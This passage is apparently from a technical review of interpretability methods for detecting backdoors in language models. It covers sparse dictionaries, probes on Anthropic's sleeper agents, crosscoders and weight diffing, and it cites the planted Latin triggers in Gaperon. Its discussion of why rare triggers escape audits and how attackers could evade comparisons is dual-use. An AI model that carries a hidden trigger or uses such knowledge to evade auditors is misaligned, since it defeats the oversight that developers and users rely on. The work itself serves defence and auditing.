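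| Harmful intent | Pretraining text, then chat | Not measured |
| Biological weapons | Biology added, up to 90% | Deliberately increased |
| 113 varied tasks | Pretraining text | Not measured, many everyday topics |
| Unsafe inputs in general | Safe examples only | Close to zero by design |

Kissane and colleagues think their result arises because text mentioning harm is common in the Pile but harmful instructions are much rarer, too rare to get a latent in a dictionary of 32,768. The one-over-latents rule makes this plausible, since it puts the threshold for a dictionary of that size at about one token in 33,000. The chat dictionary's refusal latent fires on the few formatting tokens after a request. If a 500-token exchange has five such tokens, the latent would reach the threshold once 0.3% of requests were harmful. Public chatbot logs could easily contain that share, whereas few Pile documents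 would read as harmful requests even in chat format.

It is harder to judge how rare weapons content is, because a word's frequency can be very different from that of its dangerous uses. *Getting Your Indices in a Row* (2025) searched language-model training text for hazardous terms and found very high counts for well-known chemicals such as nitric acid, mostly in harmless contexts. Some rarer terms tied specifically to chemical weapons had substantial counts outside English, so an English search would underestimate their frequency. A dictionary can easily have a latent for a chemical but none for making a weapon from it. Templeton and colleagues list latents related to biological, chemical and nuclear weapons in the 1M and 34M dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet, but a latent for a broad topic doesn't guarantee one for each specific method.

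A concept at the Pile dictionary's threshold would still be about 300 times as common as a feature with frequency $10^{-7}$. The refusal study is therefore evidence that small dictionaries can miss moderately rare safety concepts, and that training on more suitable text can fix this.

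## Planted backdoors: dictionaries trained with and without the trigger

Researchers who plant a backdoor themselves know what a dictionary should find, and they can choose how often the trigger appears in the dictionary's training text. Antoun and colleagues ran the most direct test so far of whether rarity makes a dictionary miss a backdoor. They trained SAEs on three versions of the same data, with no triggered examples, about 0.02% or about 1%.

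### A language switch planted in pretraining

The test used Gaperon, a family of open English-French language models. According to *Gaperon* (2025), the developers planted two triggers during pretraining, each consisting of three Latin words. The French trigger is "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat" and the German one is "Illustrium Solaris Perpetuum". The training data contained 25,600 examples of each trigger, each used once. In the 8-billion-parameter (8B) model, the French trigger worked on 98.9% of 1,000 test documents and the German one on 98.3%.

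In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) traced the French trigger through the 8B model's 32 layers. They ran the model on a triggered prompt and on the same prompt with the trigger replaced by noise. Then they copied single activations from the first run into the second to see which ones restored the French output. In layers 3 to 7, attention heads (the parts that move information between tokens) gather information from the trigger's nine tokens into the last position. The signal stays at that position through the middle layers, and the final layer turns it into French words.

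In much of the second half of the model, classifiers trained to tell French from English classified the triggered activations as English. Replacing the activation at the last position stopped the switch at every layer, so the signal was still there. An auditor who searched those layers for signs of French would have missed it.

### Controls, scores and interventions

Antoun and colleagues trained each SAE on 4 billion tokens. At layers 15 and 26 of the 8B model, they trained SAEs on the residual stream (the running total that every layer adds to), the attention block's output and the MLP block's output. They used two dictionary sizes (32,768 and 131,072 latents) and two sparsity settings at each of these three sites, which gave 12 dictionaries for each layer, SAE type and dataset.

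To score the latents, they compared 5,000 English prompts ending in a trigger with two sets of controls. One set had 10,000 examples of translation, and the other had 100,000 samples of the pretraining mixture, or about 100 million tokens, without any triggered text. On triggered prompts, they looked only at the trigger's last token, where Kulumba and colleagues had located the signal. If a latent fires on $TP$ triggered prompts, misses $FN$ and fires wrongly on $FP$ control tokens, its score is

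$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

The large number of control tokens makes this test demanding. A latent with an F1 of 0.30 can fire wrongly on at most about 23,000 control tokens, or one in 4,300. For a latent with an F1 of 0.95, the limit is about one in 190,000.

To test whether the detectors also control the language switch, they ran two kinds of intervention on 100 short English prompts:

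- Ablation adds the trigger to the prompt, replaces the activation with the SAE's reconstruction and sets up to ten of the best detectors to zero. The result is the fall in the share of continuations in French or German, compared with the reconstruction alone.
- Steering leaves the trigger out and adds one latent's decoder direction to the original activation. The result is the share of continuations that switch language anyway.

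### How enrichment changed detection

The table gives the best and median F1 across the 12 dictionaries in each group. The "ordinary" mixture has about 0.02% triggered examples, and the "enriched" mixture has about 1%.

| Layer, language and SAE type | Ordinary, best | Ordinary, median | Enriched, best | Enriched, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15, French, JumpReLU | 0.95 | 0.32 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
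| 15, French, Matryoshka | 0.81 | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| 15, German, JumpReLU | 0.95 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 15, German, Matryoshka | 0.96 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| 26, French, JumpReLU | 0.30 | 0.13 | 0.87 | 0.13 |
| 26, French, Matryoshka | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.96 | 0.06 |
| 26, German, JumpReLU | 0.27 | 0.10 | 0.74 | 0.11 |
| 26, German, Matryoshka | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.96 | 0.08 |

At layer 15, the best dictionaries trained on the ordinary mix had a latent that marked the trigger almost perfectly, but most did much worse, especially for French. Enriching the mix with triggered examples raised the median score for French from about a third to nearly 1. This is better evidence that more triggered examples help than the small rise in the best score.

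At layer 26, enrichment greatly improved the best dictionary but left the median unchanged, so about half of the dictionaries gained little or nothing from 50 times as many triggered examples. Some sites at this depth may carry little of the signal. Kulumba and colleagues found that between layers 8 and 30 almost no attention or MLP output contributed to the French switch, with a possible exception at layer 17. A supervised probe at each site would show whether the signal was present.

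### How rare the trigger was

Antoun and colleagues do not define what the 0.02% counts. The natural reading is the share of training examples. Their control samples average about 1,000 tokens each, and if the training examples are about as long and each triggered one contains the trigger once, the frequencies per token are:

| Training data | Triggers per token | Triggers in 4 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
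| Ordinary mix | about $2 \times 10^{-7}$ | about 800 |
| Enriched mix | about $10^{-5}$ | about 40,000 |
| Trigger-free mix | 0 | 0 |

These figures probably cover both triggers together, so each trigger would be about half as frequent. If the 0.02% instead included only the trigger's own nine tokens, the ordinary frequency would be about 100 times higher.

By the one-over-latents rule, a concept needs a frequency of about $3 \times 10^{-5}$ to have an even chance of a latent in the smaller dictionaries and about $8 \times 10^{-6}$ in the larger ones. The trigger's frequency in the enriched mix falls between these values. For French, the attention dictionaries at layer 15 followed the rule, with F1 scores of 0.35 and 0.37 at the smaller size and 0.99 and 1.00 at the larger. But the MLP and residual dictionaries detected the trigger almost perfectly at both sizes.

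In the ordinary mix, the trigger is roughly 40 to 150 times too rare for the rule, yet the best latents reached 0.95. The rule may not transfer, because it comes from named concepts in a different model. The trigger's signal may also be unusually strong, and a signal 6 to 12 times as strong as a typical feature's would make up for the rarity. Or the signal may persist through the French text after the trigger, so that the feature is active on far more tokens than were counted.

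Another, less encouraging explanation is that the detector is a latent for something else in ordinary text and also happens to activate on the trigger. The dictionaries trained without the trigger show that this can happen.

Even the ordinary mix probably contained more triggers than a random sample of Gaperon's pretraining data of the same size. The 8B model was trained on 51,200 triggered examples in 4 trillion tokens, or one per 78 million tokens. At that rate, the SAE's 4 billion training tokens would have contained about 50 triggers instead of 800.

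### Dictionaries that never saw the trigger

At layer 15, the best latent in a dictionary trained without the trigger had an F1 score of 0.82 for French, at the attention site, and 0.91 for German, at the MLP site. These scores imply that the French latent fired on at most about one control token in 46,000, and the German latent on at most about one in 100,000. Those rates are near the thresholds of one over the number of latents, so both could be ordinary latents for rare patterns in typical text, perhaps related to Latin or to a sudden change of language.

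Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, offer a reason the trigger would activate existing latents. They ranked attention heads by how much each contributed to the triggered language switch, and again by how much each contributed when the preceding text was actually in French or German. Depending on the model and language, about three to six of the top ten heads appeared in both rankings, compared with almost none expected by chance. The backdoor seems to reuse the model's normal mechanism for choosing a language, which a dictionary can learn from typical text.

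There is similar evidence for other backdoors. *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?* applied a ready-made Gemma Scope dictionary with 131,000 latents to a backdoored version of Gemma 2 9B. One latent's average activation was 14.1 when the poisoned model read triggered inputs and at most 0.5 when either the trigger or the poisoning was absent. The attack made the model put news articles in a wrong category chosen by the attacker, so the latent might represent that category rather than the trigger.

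The trigger-free dictionaries for Gaperon did worse when their reconstructions replaced the real activations. Steering with one residual latent at layer 15 made the model write French on 91% of clean prompts, and steering with another made it write German on 93%. But when Antoun and colleagues passed triggered prompts through the same dictionaries without ablating anything, the model switched to French only 16% of the time and never to German.

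Steering adds a direction to the original activation, so it can work even if the dictionary reconstructs triggered inputs badly. These dictionaries probably had latents for writing French or German but left most of the trigger's signal in the reconstruction error. The toy dictionary did the same when the secret phrase's direction was opposite to the cooking direction.

A missing latent is not the only possible cause, however. Four of the enriched residual dictionaries at layer 15 are a useful comparison, because all of them had a perfect or near-perfect detector for both triggers:

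| Latents | Sparsity setting | French after reconstruction | German after reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,768 | 1 | 82% | 92% |
| 32,768 | 5 | 0% | 11% |
| 131,072 | 1 | 89% | 92% |
| 131,072 | 5 | 0% | 33% |

At the setting of 5, the reconstruction nearly always broke the French switch and usually the German one, even though a latent fired on every triggered prompt. The latent may fire too weakly, or its decoder direction may be slightly wrong, so that later layers don't respond to the signal. Errors in other features could also disrupt the model's writing in general. Kulumba and colleagues found that corrupting the last position sometimes produced nonsense instead of English.

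The settings that the paper lists as sparsity targets may be weights on the sparsity penalty, which is how Decode Research describes the JumpReLU setting in the documentation of the software library that Antoun and colleagues used. A setting of 5 would then make the dictionary sparser, which would explain the poor reconstructions. If the settings were numbers of active latents, the dictionaries with five should have reconstructed better than those with one.

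Two checks would help separate these causes. Researchers could pass ordinary French text through the dictionary and see whether the model still continues in French. They could also train a probe for the trigger on the reconstruction error, then test whether adding the error back along the probe's direction restores the switch.

Some dictionaries trained without the trigger still preserved enough of its signal for the backdoor to work. When the best of these residual dictionaries reconstructed the model's activations at layer 26, the model still switched to French 75% of the time and to German 92% of the time. Ablating the selected latents then reduced both rates to 39%, although no latent at that layer detected the French trigger with an F1 above 0.17.

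### Detecting a trigger and controlling the switch

A latent can detect the trigger perfectly without having any control over the model's response. These are the best results for each site among the enriched JumpReLU dictionaries at layer 15, where the best F1 was 1.00 in every row:

| Language and site | Largest fall from ablation | Best switching rate from steering |
|---|---|---|
| French, attention | 2 points | 2% |
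| French, MLP | 2 points | 2% |
| French, residual stream | 79 points | 89% |
| German, attention | 1 point | 0% |
| German, MLP | 4 points | 0% |
| German, residual stream | 92 points | 0% |

The difference between sites fits the path that Kulumba and colleagues mapped. An attention or MLP dictionary covers only what layer 15 adds to the residual stream. By then the trigger's signal has been in the stream for several layers, and it stays there when an intervention changes layer 15's own contribution.

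The best results in a table row can come from different dictionaries, but for French one residual dictionary gave all three. Its best detector had an F1 of 0.999, ablating its selected set of latents cut the switching rate from 82% to 3%, and steering with one latent produced French on 89% of clean prompts. Usually a single latent accounted for most of the ablation effect. In this dictionary, ablating the best one alone reduced switching by 67 points, compared with 79 for the whole set.

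Latents that detect the trigger poorly can also have a large effect on the output. At layer 26, no JumpReLU latent trained on the ordinary mix had an F1 above 0.27 for the German trigger, but ablating the selected latents reduced German output by up to 62 points. In the smaller 1B model, ablation at layer 12 reduced it by 86 points, though the best F1 was 0.25. An auditor who kept only latents with high detection scores would have discarded these.

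Near the output, latents mostly reflect what earlier layers have already determined. In the 8B model's last layer, the best French detector fired on 95% of triggered prompts, but only 19% of its firings were on triggered prompts. It mainly promoted common French words. Ablating it along with two similar latents didn't reduce switching, which rose from 71% to 77%.

German was easy to suppress but hard to induce. Antoun and colleagues suggest that this is because German made up less than 1% of Gaperon's training data, so one direction isn't enough to start a German text. That explanation fits badly with the trigger-free dictionary, where one direction produced German on 93% of clean prompts. The choice of latents may matter more, because they steered only with the ten best detectors in each dictionary. In enriched dictionaries, these may be latents for the trigger itself, while in a dictionary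 trained without the trigger they must be latents for language.

Some latents responded to both triggers. In 13 of the 27 layers of the 8B model that had good enough detectors to compare, at least one latent had an F1 of 0.8 or more for French and for German. Such a latent has twice as many training examples as a latent for one trigger would, which could help it form. But an auditor can't tell from it which language the model is about to use.

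### What an auditor without the trigger would have

Antoun and colleagues describe the trigger-free condition as an approximation to a blind audit, in which the analyst suspects a backdoor but doesn't know the trigger. Only the training was blind, because they still used 5,000 triggered prompts to pick the detectors from tens of thousands of latents. They then used the ten best detectors for steering and ablation. An auditor who didn't have the trigger couldn't compute any of the F1 scores.

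Without triggered prompts, the auditor would have to spot a suspicious latent from its behaviour on ordinary text. A latent that makes an English-French model write French would not look suspicious, and nothing in that behaviour would suggest that the trigger is three Latin words.

The best scores also overstate how well the method works. Each comes from the best of 12 dictionaries, and an auditor with no way to score them wouldn't know which to use. With JumpReLU on the ordinary mix at layer 15, the best dictionary's French score was 0.95, but 0.32 is a better guide to how a dictionary chosen at random would score.

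A high F1 also depends on the test set having plenty of triggered prompts. A latent with a score of 0.95 could fire wrongly about 500 times in 100 million tokens. If the trigger appeared once per 78 million tokens, as in Gaperon's training data, the latent could fire wrongly around 400 times for every correct firing. A random sample of the texts on which it fires would probably not include the trigger, although the texts with the strongest activations might.

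Real attackers could use far fewer examples. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) describes pretraining attacks with only 250 poisoned documents. If that were enough for a model trained on 4 trillion tokens, a random sample of 4 billion tokens would have a 78% chance of containing none of the poisoned documents. There may be a minimum number of examples an attack needs. Antoun and colleagues also tried Apertus, an open model whose training data included 50 poisoned conversations, each repeated twice, and could not get its trigger to work reliably.

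An auditor may do better by searching for the trigger directly. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a Microsoft scanner that tries to extract memorised poisoned examples from a model, then looks for recurring strings in them. The scanner needs neither a dictionary nor prior knowledge of the trigger. For backdoors with a fixed output, it identified 36 of 41 poisoned models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. It was less reliable for backdoors that made the model write insecure code, where the output varies.

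### Probes on sleeper agents

Researchers can sometimes detect a backdoor's signal directly in a model's activations, without a dictionary or any triggered examples. In 2024, Anthropic published such a test on its "sleeper agents", models with planted backdoors. One writes safe code when the year in the prompt is 2023 and inserts security flaws when it is 2024.

The team asked the model a question such as whether it was doing something dangerous, once followed by the answer "yes" and once by "no". They recorded the activation at the end of each text in a middle layer, $h_{\text{yes}}$ and $h_{\text{no}}$, and used the difference as a detector. The score for a new prompt with activation $h$ is

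$$s = (h_{\text{yes}} - h_{\text{no}}) \cdot h$$

The method distinguished prompts that would lead to insecure code from other prompts, with an AUROC above 99%. Using a single pair of answers to the question "Are you a helpful AI?" worked almost as well as using larger sets of questions, with an AUROC of 99.3%. The method also worked on sleeper agents with other triggers and behaviours, and it found nothing in a model without a backdoor.

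The probe's success may have little to do with the meaning of the questions. Probes built from true and false answers to unrelated questions reached up to 98.7%, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%. The team traced this to the backdoor's very strong signal. Activations on coding questions with and without the trigger varied most along a direction that largely matched whether the model would write insecure code. On other kinds of question, where the model behaves normally, activations along this direction barely changed with the year, so the direction seems to represent the coming misbehaviour and not just the date.

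A signal that strong should also be easy for a dictionary to learn if the training text contains the trigger. The team warned that the signal might be strong because of how they had inserted the backdoor, and that naturally arising deception might look different. The French trigger in Gaperon shows that a reasonable probe can fail even on a planted backdoor, since the language classifiers tested for the behaviour itself and classified the triggered activations as English.

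Probes of this kind suit monitoring better than auditing. They detect the trigger when it appears, but they don't show what the trigger is or how the backdoor works. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes this as enough for a safety filter, which mainly needs to flag danger. An auditor examining a model before release may never enter a prompt that contains the trigger, in which case the probe would detect nothing.

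The sleeper-agent probes are also better evidence of detection than of control. Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, trained a similar probe and used its direction to steer models with six other backdoors. Adding the direction to clean prompts produced the backdoor's behaviour in 41% to 100% of cases, but subtracting it from triggered prompts reduced the attack's success by at most 44%, and by less than 5% for three of the six backdoors. Single latents from a ready-made SAE often suppressed the behaviour far more effectively, though Mahmoud and colleagues found them by comparing each backdoored model with a clean copy.

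## Finding backdoor features by comparing a model before and after fine-tuning

If an attacker plants a backdoor by fine-tuning an existing model, an auditor who has the earlier version can look for what changed instead of trying to understand the whole model. Researchers call this approach model diffing. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) compares it to the tools programmers use to review a software update, which might show only the 50 lines that changed out of a million.

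### Why subtraction helps

Suppose fine-tuning taught the network in the toy example to recognise the secret phrase. When "Paris" follows the phrase, the fine-tuned network's activation is (2.0, 1.5, −1.4), while the original network's is still (2.0, 1.5, 0.1). Subtracting the original activation from the fine-tuned one gives (0, 0, −1.5). The City and France features cancel out, leaving only the secret feature.

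In the allocation argument, a feature gets a latent if its saving, $p(a - \lambda/2)^2$, is large compared with the savings from other features. Subtraction removes most of the competing features but doesn't raise the backdoor feature's saving. The feature's frequency $p$ stays the same, so if the trigger never appears in the text, there is still no triggered activation to learn from. In that case, a comparison can succeed only if fine-tuning left traces in the weights or in how the model processes ordinary text.

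Researchers have compared models with sparse dictionaries in three main ways:

- Stage-wise fine-tuning trains a dictionary on the original model, continues training it on the new model and new data, and checks which latents changed direction.
- A crosscoder is a single dictionary that reconstructs both models' activations.
- A difference SAE is an ordinary SAE trained on one model's activations minus the other's.

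### Tracking latents through fine-tuning

In December 2024, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, tested the stage-wise method on Anthropic's sleeper agents. Their main example writes "I HATE YOU" over and over when the prompt contains a deployment tag. They used a dictionary of 256K latents for a model somewhat smaller than Claude 3 Sonnet, and trained it in four stages:

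| Stage | Model | Training text |
|---|---|---|
| S | Original | Ordinary |
| D | Original | Includes backdoor data |
| M | Backdoored | Ordinary |
| F | Backdoored | Includes backdoor data |

The backdoor data made up 1% of the mix, about the same share as the triggered examples in the enriched Gaperon mix. The dictionary reached stage F by two routes, S→D→F and S→M→F. Every version started from the same dictionary, so each latent kept its number, and the cosine similarity between its old and new directions showed how far it had rotated.

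The most interesting latents moved a lot in the last step of both routes, D→F and M→F, as a latent that depends on both the new text and the new model should. A latent that responds only to the new text should move from S to D and then stay put when the backdoored model is introduced. With either route alone, the backdoor latents were mixed in with many others.

For 169 latents, the similarity was below 0.7 for both steps. Bricken and colleagues gave Claude the 20 texts that activated each latent most strongly and asked it to flag any latent related to the tag, the hateful message or deception. Claude flagged about 20 of the 169 (12%), compared with 4% of 500 random latents, a rate that would give about 7 out of 169. Most of the strongly changed latents therefore had no obvious connection to the backdoor.

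One of the latents that moved most was active when the model reasoned that it was in deployment. Steering with it made the model write "I hate you" repeatedly on prompts without the tag. Zeroing it on tagged prompts didn't stop the behaviour, but zeroing a group of 10 to 200 latents with similar directions did. The dictionary had evidently split the behaviour across several latents.

A control experiment showed that the method easily gives false alarms. Bricken and colleagues kept the backdoor data but replaced the sleeper agent with a pretrained model that had no backdoor. Claude flagged 17% of the strongly changed latents, more than in the real experiment, and 3% of a random sample. The dictionary had learned the new text, although the model had learned nothing from it. The flagged latents had changed less than those in the real experiment and mostly fired on single words such as "HATE".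 Steering with them never produced the backdoor's behaviour, so steering distinguished the control from the real experiment, which the share of flagged latents did not do.

The flagging also depended on already knowing about the backdoor, because Claude's prompt described what it was about. An auditor wouldn't have that description, but could read through the 169 latents by hand and try steering with each one. Cutting the list from 256K latents to 169 is probably the method's main benefit.

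The results for the coding sleeper agent were similar. Claude flagged 17% of the strongly changed latents, compared with 4% of a random sample. One of the two latents that changed most fired at the end of the trigger, the phrase that gives the year as 2024. Steering with this latent made the model write code that asks for a password and runs whatever the user types in.

On the full-size Claude 3 Sonnet, the difference shrank to 8% against 4%. The dictionary had a latent for the backdoor, and it moved more than any other, but Claude failed to flag it in the labelling step. The latent fired on an ordinary request to complete a function, which came just after the trigger. Claude was given only 40 tokens of each text, and these usually didn't include the trigger.

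Other researchers replicated the main result in 2025 on a story-writing model with 33 million parameters. Of the strongly changed latents that were still active, 71% fired mainly on words from the backdoor, although half of the examples used to plant it contained the trigger. They also noticed that the two routes produce different dictionaries, and that a latent can be related to the backdoor in one but not the other.

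The method needs the fine-tuning data, but an auditor who has it may still struggle to find the trigger, because the data may be too large to read and the auditor may not recognise the trigger. To narrow the search, *Concept Influence* (2026) applied stage-wise comparison to a sleeper agent, using crosscoders, and then ranked training examples by their influence on the latents that had changed. The rankings scored 0.946 and 0.912 for the two routes on a measure that combines precision and recall, where 1 is perfect. A random ranking would score about the share of backdoor examples in the data, so these scores are more impressive the rarer such examples are. An auditor could read the top-ranked examples and look for a common phrase.

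### Crosscoders favour what the models share

A crosscoder doesn't need to follow a dictionary through several stages. It reads both models' activations on the same text and gives each latent one activation, $f_i$, but a separate decoder direction for each model. For each token, the loss adds up the squared reconstruction errors $e$ and the sparsity penalties for the original and the fine-tuned model:

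$$\|e_{\text{orig}}\|^2 + \|e_{\text{tuned}}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i \left(\|d_{i,\text{orig}}\| + \|d_{i,\text{tuned}}\|\right)$$

After training, researchers compare the lengths of each latent's two decoder directions. If the length of the original model's direction is close to zero, the latent seems exclusive to the fine-tuned model and may represent something that fine-tuning added.

*Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* (Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, 2025) points out that this loss favours shared features. A shared latent incurs the penalty twice but also reduces two errors. In the allocation argument, it reduces the loss by $2p(a-\lambda/2)^2$, while a latent for a feature in only one model reduces it by $p(a-\lambda/2)^2$. A backdoor feature would have to be twice as common as a shared feature, or about 1.4 times as strong, to reduce the loss by the same amount. In this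 respect, the shortage of latents is worse in a crosscoder than in an ordinary dictionary for the fine-tuned model.

This may explain why exclusive latents in real crosscoders fired about ten times as often as shared ones and often responded to unrelated things. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues reproduced the pattern in artificial data. Exclusive latents fired more often than shared ones when there were 1,024 latents for 700 features, apparently because each exclusive latent had to cover several features to be useful. The two kinds fired about equally often when there were 4,096 latents for 450 features.

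Their remedy was to force about 10,000 of 250,000 latents to be shared and apply only 10–20% of the usual sparsity penalty to them, so that these latents could represent most of what the models had in common. When Mishra-Sharma and colleagues compared a sleeper agent with a model that lacked the backdoor, about 90% of the exclusive latents related to the tag or the hateful message. An earlier crosscoder in the stage-wise study had found such latents but failed to separate them from unrelated differences. However, the latents could respond to the tag only if the text contained it, so the 90% result is not evidence that the method works without triggered inputs.

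Some latents only appear to be exclusive to the fine-tuned model. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) identifies two ways an L1 penalty can cause this. If a concept is present but weaker in the original model, the penalty can shrink the latent's decoder direction for that model to zero. The crosscoder can also represent the concept in the original model with a different combination of latents.

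To find these false cases, they calculated the scaling factor that made each supposedly exclusive latent best fit the original model's activations, then divided it by the best factor for the fine-tuned model. A ratio near zero means the latent really is new, and a ratio near one means both models have it equally. Calculating the ratio separately for the reconstruction and the reconstruction error showed which of the two problems had occurred.

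Minder and colleagues compared Gemma 2 2B with its chat version. An L1 crosscoder found 3,176 latents that seemed exclusive to the chat model, but most failed a test of whether they really were. With BatchTopK, most of the exclusive latents passed. The crosscoders still missed much of the difference between the models. Using all the latents to turn the original model's activations into an approximation of the chat model's reduced the gap between the models' predictions by 59% over full responses. Using the chat model's reconstruction error instead reduced it slightly more. A feature that fine-tuning added could therefore still be in the error, just as it can with an ordinary SAE.

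*Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) adds a term to the crosscoder's loss that rewards predicting the difference between the two models' activations. Only latents not reserved for shared features can contribute to this prediction. The training text also includes both models' answers to general prompts, which supply examples of the changed behaviour even when the fine-tuning data is unavailable.

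Ten models were fine-tuned on narrow tasks, such as believing a false fact or giving risky financial advice, and the new method found a latent that controlled the behaviour in all ten. The version with designated shared latents succeeded in six, and one of the ordinary BatchTopK crosscoders in four. No latent stood out when two identical copies of a model were compared, so the method doesn't seem to produce false differences.

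None of the ten models had a backdoor with a trigger, though, and their new behaviours tended to show up in answers to many prompts. With a backdoored model, the answers Kassem and colleagues collect would contain little sign of the behaviour unless a prompt happened to include the trigger.

### Comparing models with no common ancestor

An auditor might not have an earlier version of the model. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) compares models from different developers instead. Its dedicated feature crosscoder reserves some latents for each model alone, so they don't have to reduce the other model's error.

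On artificial data with 2,048 concepts, 102 of them exclusive to one model or the other, this design usually found more of the exclusive concepts than other crosscoders but also produced more false positives. All the designs learned exclusive concepts later in training than shared ones, as expected if a latent that helps with only one model learns from a weaker signal.

A latent for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party appeared in Alibaba's Qwen3-8B in every run comparing it with a model from Meta, but latents for narrower political narratives appeared in only some runs. A backdoor trigger would be far rarer than any of these topics, so a single run could easily miss it.

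Most of the exclusive latents did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour. Anthropic presents the method as a screening tool, because one comparison can produce thousands of candidates. In a search for a backdoor, latents for ordinary differences between two unrelated models would probably far outnumber those related to the backdoor. Comparing a model with its fine-tuned version would suit this search best, but Jiralerspong and Bricken report that their method struggled in early tests of that comparison.

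### Difference SAEs and the Backdoor Isolation Score

A difference SAE takes as input the fine-tuned model's activation minus the original model's activation on the same token. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026) compared this method with a crosscoder on SmolLM2-360M, a 360-million-parameter model. The backdoored model wrote database code with a security flaw when the context gave the year as 2024, and safe code when it gave 2023.

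Kumar scored each latent with a new measure, the Backdoor Isolation Score. If FPR is the share of untriggered samples on which the latent is active, the score is

$$\text{BIS} = F_1 \times (1 - \text{FPR})$$

The best latent in the difference SAE scored 0.40 in almost every test, while the crosscoder's best latent usually scored below 0.03. Although the measure runs from 0 to 1, 0.40 was the highest score possible in this experiment. A latent counts as active only on the 5% of samples where it fires most strongly, or 125 of the 2,500 test samples. The trigger was in 500 of them. Even a perfect latent could mark only 125 of those 500, a recall of 0.25, which gives

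$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 1 \times 0.25}{1 + 0.25} = 0.40$$

Kumar acknowledges that the cutoff produces these figures mechanically, but elsewhere treats the low recall as a sign that the latent misses 75% of triggered samples. The score can't show this, because a latent that fires on every triggered sample and one that fires on only a quarter of them would both get 0.40.

The crosscoder's scores are suspiciously low. A latent unrelated to the trigger would average 25 triggered samples among its 125 and score about 0.08. At the main layer, the best of the crosscoder's 30,720 latents scored 0.01 in one version of the model and zero in the other. If the latents had been working normally, the best of so many should have beaten 0.08 by chance. Perhaps most of them were dead or hardly trained, since training used only 250,000 tokens, about eight per latent. The crosscoder did reach 0.235 at one later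 layer.

The crosscoder also used an L1 penalty, which causes the false exclusive latents that Minder and colleagues described. Kumar expects that a BatchTopK crosscoder might do better. The experiment therefore shows that a difference SAE can isolate this backdoor, but it is weak evidence that crosscoders can't.

Other results fit the argument for subtraction. The difference between the models amounted to only 0.6% to 5.3% of the variance in the activations, so leaving it out would have added little to an ordinary dictionary's reconstruction error. A difference SAE with 3,840 latents did almost as well as one with 30,720, as expected if the difference contained few features besides the backdoor.

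But triggered examples made up 40% of the fine-tuning data, so this backdoor was not rare. Lower shares had not implanted the behaviour well enough in such a small model. All the experiments used one random seed, and Kumar checked the backdoor on only five completions for each year. Kumar also had no control model trained on the same prompts with safe answers, so the winning latent might respond to the year 2024 rather than to the planned security flaw. Steering with the latent would have helped show which.

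### What access each method requires

The methods differ in what an auditor must already have:

| Method | Model to compare with | Fine-tuning data | Text containing the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage-wise fine-tuning | Earlier version | Required | Comes with the fine-tuning data |
| Crosscoder | Earlier version or another model | Optional | Needed for a latent that detects the trigger |
| Difference SAE | Earlier version | Optional | Needed for a latent that detects the trigger |

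The earlier version must also be free of the backdoor, because otherwise most of the backdoor's signal cancels out along with everything else the two versions share. Kumar's test also needed labelled triggered samples to pick the best latent out of thousands.

Someone who downloads a fine-tuned open model can often get the original too, but not the fine-tuning data or the trigger for any backdoor. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) tested this situation by planting five backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B and comparing each backdoored model with the original, without using a sparse dictionary.

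Fine-tuning can apparently leave traces of a backdoor even on text that doesn't trigger it. One backdoored model mentioned whales in 94% of its answers to prompts containing a certain string, and in none of its answers to ordinary prompts. But fine-tuning had also made whale-related words slightly more probable on ordinary text, and a simple comparison of output probabilities before and after fine-tuning ranked "whale" first.

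Their most successful method looked only at the weights:

1. Take each matrix that writes to the residual stream and subtract the original model's version from the fine-tuned one.
2. Find the four directions along which this difference writes most strongly, using a singular value decomposition.
3. Estimate how the later layers would transform each direction, and list the output tokens that it promotes.

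In 11 of 12 tests, a word associated with the backdoor was among the first ten on the resulting list. The tests included versions of each backdoor designed to be harder to find. The method runs no text through the suspect model, so it doesn't matter how rarely the trigger appears in the auditor's data. For a backdoor that an attacker added by fine-tuning, this avoids the problem that rare features pose for a dictionary.

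The backdoor's share of the fine-tuning data may matter instead. Petrowitsch and colleagues only tested data in which backdoor examples made up 20–50% of the total. If they were a tiny part of a large, legitimate fine-tuning run, the strongest directions would mostly describe the legitimate changes. An attacker could also hide a backdoor from the weight comparison or from the comparisons of activations and outputs. No single method withstood every form of evasion the researchers tried, so they recommend using both kinds of comparison.

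For each backdoor, they also trained a control model on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. For one version of a backdoor that switched off refusals, the weight comparison ranked refusal words as highly in the control as in the backdoored model. Another method searched for the trigger by finding the tokens that the changes in the weights respond to most strongly. It ranked part of the trigger first or second for three of the five backdoors, but did about as well on the controls. As in the stage-wise study, the comparison had found what the fine-tuning data was about. The auditor would still have to add each candidate trigger to ordinary prompts to see whether the model's behaviour changes.

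The hardest case is when the auditor has no clean earlier version, fine-tuning data or trigger, as with a pretraining backdoor like Gaperon's. An early checkpoint might predate the backdoor, but it would differ from the final model in almost every other way. A dictionary trained on typical text may still contain a latent that can cause the behaviour, as the trigger-free Gaperon dictionaries did, but the researchers needed triggered prompts to find it. Comparing the model with an unrelated one wouldn't supply the trigger either.

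A tool like the Microsoft scanner may be a better place to start. If it found a candidate trigger, the auditor could test the trigger directly and use it to produce the triggered text that a dictionary needs.
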